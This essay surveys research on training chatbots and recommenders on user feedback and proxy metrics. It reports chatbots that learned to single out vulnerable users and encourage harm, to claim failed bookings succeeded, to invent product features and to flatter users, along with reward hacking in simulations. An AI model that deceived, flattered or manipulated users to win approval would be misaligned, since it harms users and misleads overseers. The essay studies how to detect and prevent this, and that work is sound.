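Sycophancy towards everyone is fairly easy to notice, and OpenAI saw it within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies a failure that is harder to notice, in which a chatbot misbehaves only with the people who reward it for doing so.

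The researchers started with small chatbots that already had safety training, and used other language models instead of real users to talk to them and give feedback. They covered four kinds of use: therapy-style conversations, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. In each one, some harmful or dishonest replies could earn approval, and after a few rounds of training the chatbots produced such replies reliably. For example, the chatbot learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded, since the simulated user couldn't see the error.

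In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some simulated users vulnerable, meaning they would approve of encouragement to do something harmful. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

An invented example shows why the reward favours this. Suppose 98 users out of 100 approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 20% of the time. The other two approve of sound advice 40% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4 = 79.2 approvals, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns 21.4. Giving sound advice to the 98 and harmful encouragement to the other two earns 80.2, the most any policy can get. The company would see approval rise by one point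 and would probably take this as an improvement.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same on them as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking.

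The researchers wrote the simulated users' reactions and call their setup for risky choices unrealistic, so the simulations can't show how often this happens in real products. They do show that the training method can produce such a strategy if some users would reward it, and a few real users plausibly would. A company with Dana's conversations could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If she gives a thumbs-up whenever the chatbot takes her side late at night, it could learn to take her side then and be more balanced at noon.

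### Why people rate sycophancy highly

Randomised experiments with real people show that approval can rise while good judgement declines. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first compared 11 chatbots with human advice and found that the chatbots endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The chatbots also said the writer was not at fault 51% of the time when given posts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

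The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, randomly assigning each person to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic version. People who talked to the sycophantic version became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

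A system that chose advisers by either user ratings or users' intention to return would have picked the worse one for Dana and her sister. The experiment measured people's intentions straight after one conversation but didn't check whether they went on to apologise, and some may have changed their minds later.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, looked for slower effects in a three-week study of 1,364 people. They had people discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one or one that challenged them, while a control group used none. The sycophantic chatbot left people feeling more understood after each conversation, and this feeling grew over the three weeks.

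By the end, those people were less satisfied with their conversations with other people than users of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not detectably differ in how much time they spent with others. The researchers suggest that the chatbot made people feel almost as understood as their friends did, so the friends seemed less special. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication.

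In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Letting people choose their chatbot's personality therefore wouldn't remove the problem.

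### A month with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative trial for choosing a reward. The researchers varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing a personal interest. They set this strength on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm) by directly changing the model's internal activity. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a setting and asked them to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

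In the first session, people rated the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warmer chatbots and grown to like the colder ones. People never found the warmer chatbots more helpful. A company that trained on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people would like a warm chatbot a month later.

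People's desire for the chatbot changed differently from their enjoyment of it. People with warm chatbots were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and the gap widened over the month. They were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. So a reward based on return visits might favour warmth even if people enjoyed it less and kept returning out of habit.

Four weeks of warmth from a chatbot had no detectable effect on people's emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and no significant effect on their social health. The researchers had also randomly assigned the topic, and people who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

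Individual participants differed from the average here too. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and estimate that warm chatbots add one such person for every 23 who use them. This classification relies on changes in a few self-reported scores, so it isn't a diagnosis of dependence. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access.

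People liked moderate warmth best and disliked the warmest setting. A company that maximised ratings would therefore choose a setting of about +0.5, well short of the extreme, but attachment also peaked there. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at 0.28.

### What other trials can and can't show

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Longer daily use was associated with greater loneliness, less time spent with other people, and more emotional dependence on the chatbot at the end of the trial.

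That result is a correlation, because people chose how long to talk to the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but a bad month might have made someone lonelier and also led them to use the chatbot more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being, but other events in people's lives might explain that result too.

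Fang and colleagues randomised the mode (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) and the kind of topic. After adjusting for time spent, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on ChatGPT than people who typed. But the mode also affected how long people used ChatGPT, from 4.4 minutes a day for text to 6.2 for the expressive voice, and adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias a randomised comparison. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it.

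Other randomised trials have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask chatbots for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots had information about the person from a survey or from earlier conversations. People's views of the chatbots changed over the five days, mostly regardless of whether the chatbots had this information, but personalisation affected how people sought advice and what they disclosed.

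Fixed instructions or settings determined each chatbot's behaviour in these trials, and none of the chatbots was learning from the participants. The trials can therefore show which behaviours a reward might favour, but not how much training on that reward would change a chatbot's behaviour.

### Asking after the consequences

One remedy is to ask for feedback later. When Dana rates advice on the spot, she is partly rating her own forecast of how it will turn out, and the chatbot can raise that forecast without improving the outcome. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put the difference this way:

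immediate rating: expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight rating: expected benefit, given what happens when the user acts on the advice

Waiting for the real consequences of a chatbot's advice is slow, and some would be harmful, so one method simulates them. A language model plays the user, decides what to do based on the advice, and rates the chatbot only after a second simulation shows how the decision turned out. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised, so raising false hopes doesn't improve its rating.

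The main tests used a shopping assistant. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight said that none did. As training on immediate ratings continued, simulated satisfaction rose while the real benefit to the customer fell below zero.

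The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating on the spot (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, from choices to return the product | 64% | 23% |
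| Benefit (−1 for an unsuitable product, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two received nearly the same ratings on the spot, but their ratings after the outcome differed by more than a point. This is good evidence for delaying the rating when the outcome is a fact that the user soon discovers, as when a shopper learns within minutes whether a television has 8K resolution.

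Dana's row with her sister is harder to simulate, because the simulator would have to predict whether an apology on Tuesday improves the relationship by spring, and nobody has the data to check that prediction. If the simulator wrongly predicted that apologies always work, the chatbot would learn to recommend them every time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Hindsight can also be biased when the chatbot has changed what the person values, because the person then judges the outcome by those changed values.

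### What developers say they measure

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also said it had changed how it uses feedback since the sycophancy update, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

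Whether people did what they came for is a better measure than minutes spent, and is close to the stated goals that health apps use. But OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement how it measures this, or whether it is part of the reward. The log may show whether a chatbot fixed a spreadsheet, but not whether Dana made up with her sister, because that happens outside the chat.

In the same statement, OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that daily and weekly user numbers keep reaching "all-time highs". Tracking return visits is compatible with giving up time spent as a measure of success, but return visits are a flawed measure too. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people were more willing to go back to the chatbot that made them less willing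 to apologise.

### The case for a longer horizon

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a position paper by Google researchers, argues that developers should train chatbots for their effects over months and years. It compares immediate benefits with possible later harms in four areas: thinking skills, relationships, emotional life, and people's sense of identity and control. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose productivity rose with AI while their expertise gradually declined. A satisfaction survey in the first month would probably have missed this decline, because the specialists were getting more done.

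According to the paper, developers should identify when short-term and long-term aims conflict and state whose welfare they are weighing. The paper does not propose replacing immediate preferences with one fixed idea of what is good for people. It also acknowledges the risk of paternalism, since people and cultures differ about what a good life is.

The main objection is that nobody yet has a validated long-run reward to replace ratings. The paper largely concedes this. Diary studies and long surveys are hard to run at scale, and they face the same delay and attribution problems as recommenders. The paper calls for new ways to turn such evidence into training objectives, but doesn't supply a reward that a company could use now.

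The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how hard it would be to train a chatbot on measures of well-being. They used established well-being scales, thousands of conversations and large differences between chatbots, and still found no effect of warmth on health after four weeks. The warmth may have been harmless, or four weeks may have been too short to show an effect. Either way, a reward based on those scales would have given the chatbot almost nothing to learn from, even though people's attachment was changing. A longer trial could help settle whether the warmth was harmless, but its results couldn't be used to choose an individual reply, such as the one to Dana at 11:40.

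## Combining proxies and testing them

A well-being scale that barely changes in four weeks is too slow for choosing a chatbot's next reply, but engineers can use it to check a reward they build from faster signals. Most companies already combine several such signals, and how they combine them determines which of their faults end up in the reward.

### Weights and limits

The usual method is a weighted sum. A recommender predicts how a person will react to each item and adds up the predictions:

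score = a₁ × (chance she finishes it) + a₂ × (chance she calls it worthwhile the next morning) + …

Suppose the system predicts that Dana would finish a stunt clip with probability 0.8 and call it worthwhile with probability 0.3. For a cookery video, the figures are 0.5 and 0.7. If the weight on finishing, a₁, is 1 and the weight on calling it worthwhile, a₂, is 0.5, the clip scores 0.95 and the cookery video 0.85. If a₂ is raised to 2, the clip scores 1.4 and the cookery video 1.9. The predictions are the same in both cases, so whoever sets the weights decides which video Dana sees.

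A weighted sum also lets a large gain on one signal offset a loss on another. Suppose the app could send Dana a reminder every five minutes from half past ten, which would get her to sleep by eleven on 5 nights a week but lower her average next-morning rating from 3.0 to 2.4. The playlist would get her to sleep by then on 4 nights and raise the rating to 3.5. With a weight of 1 on nights and 0.5 on ratings, the reminders score higher, with 6.2 against 5.75 for the playlist.

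A constraint can prevent this. The engineers tell the system to maximise nights asleep by eleven using only policies that keep the average rating at 3.0 or above, which excludes the reminders however well they work. It also matters here when users are asked for a rating. A limit based on ratings given at the end of the session would have excluded the playlist before it could help, because it bored Dana in its first week.

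Somebody still has to choose the limit. Because there may be no policy that is best on every objective, *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) proposes learning a varied set of policies from a log and letting a person choose among them.

### Learning the weights from a long-run metric

Engineers often set weights by hand and adjust them after each experiment. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) describes how ShareChat, a social media company, learned them from data instead. The company randomly varied the weights on nine predicted reactions for 4.5 million users over three weeks. The researchers then reweighted the resulting log, as described in the section on offline learning, to estimate how any other set of weights would have performed.

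Some sets look good by chance, so the method chooses the set whose 95% confidence interval has the highest lower bound. If one set has an estimated gain of 5% ± 4% and another has 3% ± 1%, the method picks the second, because its lower bound is 2% and the first's is 1%.

The long-run metric was the number of users the app retained, but it was so noisy that the intervals included gains of up to 300%. Retention is itself a proxy for wellbeing, and the researchers replaced it with a further proxy, a combination of faster metrics chosen because it had reliably detected effects in past experiments.

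In a two-week test on 6.4 million users, the learned weights raised this combination by 0.04% to 0.27%. The number of heavy users, those with more than a set number of positive interactions, rose by 0.07% to 0.30%. Retention, defined here as returning the next day, didn't detectably change. On a second platform, with 10 million users, both retention and time spent rose slightly.

Jeunen and colleagues describe the second result as an important improvement to people's experience, but they didn't ask anyone about it. Dana is a heavy user, and an app that produced more people like her would score well on these measures. The lower bound protects a company from noise in its long-run metric, but not from choosing the wrong metric.

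### Blending a noisy metric with a proxy

Sometimes a company can measure the outcome it cares about at the end of an experiment, but too imprecisely to base a decision on. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes judging each experiment by

a × (effect on the proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on the long-run metric)

The proxy is precise but biased, since it can change when the outcome doesn't, while the long-run metric is unbiased but noisy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an index of Dana's kind of behaviour typically misjudges a change's effect on sleep ratings by 0.1 points, however many people are in the experiment. Asking people directly avoids this bias, but their ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, so small experiments give poor estimates. If the two errors are independent, the best way to combine the estimates is as follows:

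| People per group | Typical error, index alone | Typical error, ratings alone | Best weight on the index | Typical error, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% | 0.07 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 4% | 0.02 |

Chou chooses *a* differently, to maximise the total benefit from the changes a company launches, but as the experiment grows, the weight on the proxy shrinks in the same way. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) also finds that the best proxy depends on the experiment's size.

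At Netflix, Chou applied the method to 15 experiments in which clicks were the proxy and plays were the long-run metric. The best blend put 48% of the weight on plays when each group had 5 million people, and about 90% when each had 25 million.

Relying on the proxy alone can become riskier as experiments grow. Suppose a change raises clicks but not plays. A larger experiment measures the rise in clicks more precisely, so the company becomes more confident in a bad decision. In Chou's simulations, the rate of such false positives rose with sample size unless the proxy and the outcome were perfectly correlated.

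Blending a proxy with a long-run metric helps only if the metric contains information the proxy lacks. Plays and clicks both measure use, so no blend of them would show how Dana slept.

### Why a correlation breaks down

A proxy's correlation with the target is measured in situations that the old policy produced. A new policy produces different situations, and the easiest ways to raise the proxy in them may not improve the target.

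*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is above zero, across the situations and actions that occur under the old policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy that maximises such a proxy earns less true reward than the old policy did. In one example, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Cars trained on this proxy learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

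Dana's app could fail like this if it earned a point whenever she closed it by eleven. The table below uses invented data to compare her old evenings with her evenings with the playlist and with the dull videos from the section on surrogate indices. The dull videos drive her to a rival app.

| Kind of evening | Old policy | Playlist | Dull videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the app by eleven, asleep by eleven | 38% | 57% | 20% |
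| Closes the app by eleven, still awake | 2% | 3% | 75% |
| App still open at eleven, asleep in front of it | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| App still open at eleven, still awake | 58% | 38% | 5% |
| **Proxy: closes the app by eleven** | 40% | 60% | 95% |
| **Target: asleep by eleven** | 40% | 59% | 20% |
| **Correlation between the two** | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

Maximising this proxy leads to the dull videos, which halve the number of nights Dana is asleep on time, even though its correlation of 0.92 would convince most engineers that it was a good one.

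### Staying close to the old policy

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to limit how far the new policy moves from the old one. They measure the distance by

χ² = Σ (new share)² ÷ (old share) − 1

where the sum runs over every combination of situation and action. They prove that

(gain in target ÷ σ_target) ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy ÷ σ_proxy) − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

where each σ is a standard deviation under the old policy. The result holds if the new policy never enters situations that the old one never reached.

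For the playlist, χ² is 0.17, and the formula guarantees that Dana will be asleep by eleven on at least 13 more nights in every hundred. The true gain is 19. For the dull videos, χ² is 27, almost entirely because evenings when she closes the app but stays awake rise from 2% to 75%. The right-hand side is then negative, so the formula no longer guarantees any gain. A system that maximised the right-hand side would choose the playlist.

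The researchers tested this idea by training policies in simulators. In one, a policy gave insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy overemphasized saving money. Without a penalty, the policy scored −599 thousand points on patients' health, compared with −73 thousand for the old policy. With a penalty based on χ², it scored −48 thousand, close to the −43 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward.

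It mattered that the penalty covered the situations patients ended up in, because penalising only changes in the decisions gave no improvement over the old policy. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made almost the same decisions as the old one, but patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. An app could similarly strengthen a habit by sending one extra notification a night, a tiny change on any given evening.

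The same penalty makes it harder to break a habit. In the invented log from the section on offline learning, only 2% of weeks began with a weak habit. A policy that raised this to 90% would have a χ² of about 40, which is higher than that of the dull videos. The measure doesn't distinguish between evenings that are unfamiliar because Dana is cured and those that are unfamiliar because she has moved to another app. In one of the simulations, a test on managing a pandemic, this caution limited the best penalised policy to about a fifth of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward.

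The definition is also lenient when the old policy was reinforcing the habit, because a new policy that left Dana no worse off than before wouldn't count as reward hacking.

A company could move in stages, changing the policy a little, then measuring the target again and recalculating the correlation before going further. It could also measure distance from a better starting point, such as the behaviour of users who had received several weeks of the playlist at random. Both approaches require the company to measure how at least a sample of users sleep, because it can't calculate r without that data.

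### Estimating long-run value before launch

A company can estimate a new policy's long-run value from its logs before trying the policy on anyone. Importance weighting gives noisy results, and a surrogate index misses anything the early measurements don't capture. Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two methods. They split the long-run outcome into a part that early results can predict and a part that depends on the action itself, then estimate the first by reweighting the early results and the second with a predictive model.

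Reweighting by early results is less noisy than reweighting by actions because different actions often lead to the same result. In the earlier example of importance weighting, the old app offered wind-down in 2% of weeks and the new one in half, so each logged wind-down week got a weight of 25. Suppose Dana closes the app early on most nights in 60% of wind-down weeks and 10% of clickable weeks. Weeks with mostly early closes then made up 11% of the old log and would make up 35% under the new policy, so each gets a weight of about 3, whichever option the app offered.

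The estimate is unbiased if actions affect the long-run outcome only through the early results, as a surrogate index requires, or if the model correctly predicts the difference in long-run outcome between any two actions for people with the same early results. In Dana's case, the model would have to learn from the rare wind-down weeks whether the playlist improves her sleep in ways that closing the app early doesn't reflect. People must also respond as they did when the company collected the log, and the coverage problem remains for actions missing from the log.

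At Spotify, the researchers compared estimates for three recommendation policies with the results of an experiment on about 4 million people. Their method had the lowest mean squared error, and the next best method's was 9% to 15% larger. The long-term outcome was listening in the third week, and the estimates could use results from the first week of the experiment, so this was easier than forecasting six months ahead from old logs. To use the method for sleep, the company would first need six-month ratings from some of the people in its log. The method also links each action to one later outcome, so it wouldn't easily capture the effect of ten weeks of wind-down in a row.

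These estimates are most useful for deciding which policies to test in a trial. A company would be unwise to launch a policy based on its estimate alone.

### Holdouts and panels

The most reliable test after launch is a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users from whom the company withholds the change for months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven platforms run some experiments on single features for three months or longer. The workshop's participants agreed that even a few such experiments can show whether a proxy predicts long-term outcomes well.

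Holdouts have their own problems. A policy that retrains every night keeps changing, so a six-month comparison covers a series of policies. If the system also learns from the holdout's data, the two groups aren't fully separate. Short experiments tend to include too many active users and miss anyone who doesn't open the app during the test.

A holdout shows an effect on well-being only if someone measures well-being in both groups. The company could recruit a random panel before the change, pay its members to answer, and keep surveying those who delete the app. About 6,300 people per group would be enough to detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, as in the calculation for whole-policy effects in the first section. If people's answers before the change correlate at 0.7 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier answers roughly halves the number needed.

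A policy can harm some users even when its average effect is positive. Suppose a new policy raises sleep ratings by 0.05 points for 90% of users but lowers them by 0.4 points for the heaviest 10% of users. The average change is +0.005 points, which looks harmless. The company should therefore examine heavy users separately, and classify people by their use before the change, because the policy itself may alter who counts as a heavy user.

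Panel members should also say at the start whether they want to use the app less. Heavy use alone doesn't show a problem, as with the nurse who enjoys her videos after a late shift. A rise in use among people who said they wanted to cut down is much more worrying. This group may be small, so the panel should include extra people from it.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Researchers can run such a test without a platform's help. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and had them install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds. It randomly assigned the 9,386 people in the main sample to their ordinary feeds or to one of five new ranking systems, and ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

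Two of the systems moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved hostile posts down. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, a fourth replaced them with posts likely to appeal to both sides, and a fifth added news from reliable sources. The researchers registered their main outcomes in advance. The table shows the average effect of all five systems compared with ordinary feeds.

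| Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between political sides | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Well-being | −0.003 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Reported experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations (slightly worse) |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The researchers also found no significant effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and none in the short surveys they placed in people's feeds.

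The well-being questions included how often people woke up feeling fresh and rested. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from about −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations, which rules out an effect as large as the 0.09 that people gained from four weeks away from Facebook. Ranking might still affect well-being. Participants used the three sites on their computers for only about eight and a half minutes a day, and the extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones. None of the systems was designed to help people use social media less.

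Only 3,739 of the 17,095 people who installed the extension completed the final survey. Response rates for the later surveys didn't differ detectably between the new systems and the ordinary feeds, which makes serious bias from dropout less likely.

The trial is a reason not to judge a policy by one number. People became slightly less hostile to the other side but reported slightly worse experiences, mainly under the systems that added news or challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a blog post about the results, suggests that the experiences were worse because the team did too little user testing or because news about the other side is unpleasant. Time spent went up or down depending on the site, with no detectable change in well-being in either case.

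### A procedure for Dana's app

Suppose the makers of Dana's app want it to learn from return visits and next-morning ratings, provided people meet their own bedtime goals at least as often as before. They could test this reward as follows.

1. Recruit a random panel of 42,000 users before changing anything. Ask what time they want to be asleep, how often they manage it and whether they want to use the app less, and record how much they already use it. If 30% want to cut down, that gives 6,300 such people in each half of the panel.
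2. Outside the panel, run the random trial of the playlist described in the section on offline learning, so that the log contains weak habits as well as strong ones.
3. Train the policy on this log. If most of its predicted gain comes from situations the log hardly contains, try it on a small group first and ask them how they are sleeping.
4. Give the new policy to a random half of the panel for six months and keep the old one, unchanged, for the other half. Survey both halves every month, including people who leave.
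5. Then offer everyone the month's break described in the section on retention, keep badges and notifications off for another month, and count who comes back.

The makers should look first at the people who had said they wanted to cut down. The table compares those who got the new policy with those who kept the old one.

| Return visits | Nights they meet their goal | Next-morning ratings | Visits after the break | Most likely explanation |
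|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | More | Same or higher | Still more | The reward is helping them |
| Fewer | More | Higher | Fewer | The app is helping them, and return visits count against it |
| More | Fewer | Higher | Still more | They have changed their minds, perhaps because of the app |
| More | Fewer | Lower | No longer more | The reward is exploiting their habit |

The third pattern needs a further check, such as asking people whether they still want the bedtime they chose and, if not, what changed their minds. The visits after the break are only supporting evidence, because a strong habit can survive a month away.

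The makers would know the proxy was exploiting the habit if people who had asked to use the app less returned more often, while meeting their own bedtime goal on fewer nights and rating their evenings lower the next morning. This could happen even if the average user still met the condition on bedtimes. If it does, the makers should remove return visits from the reward before training another policy, because more data would only make the app better at bringing these people back.
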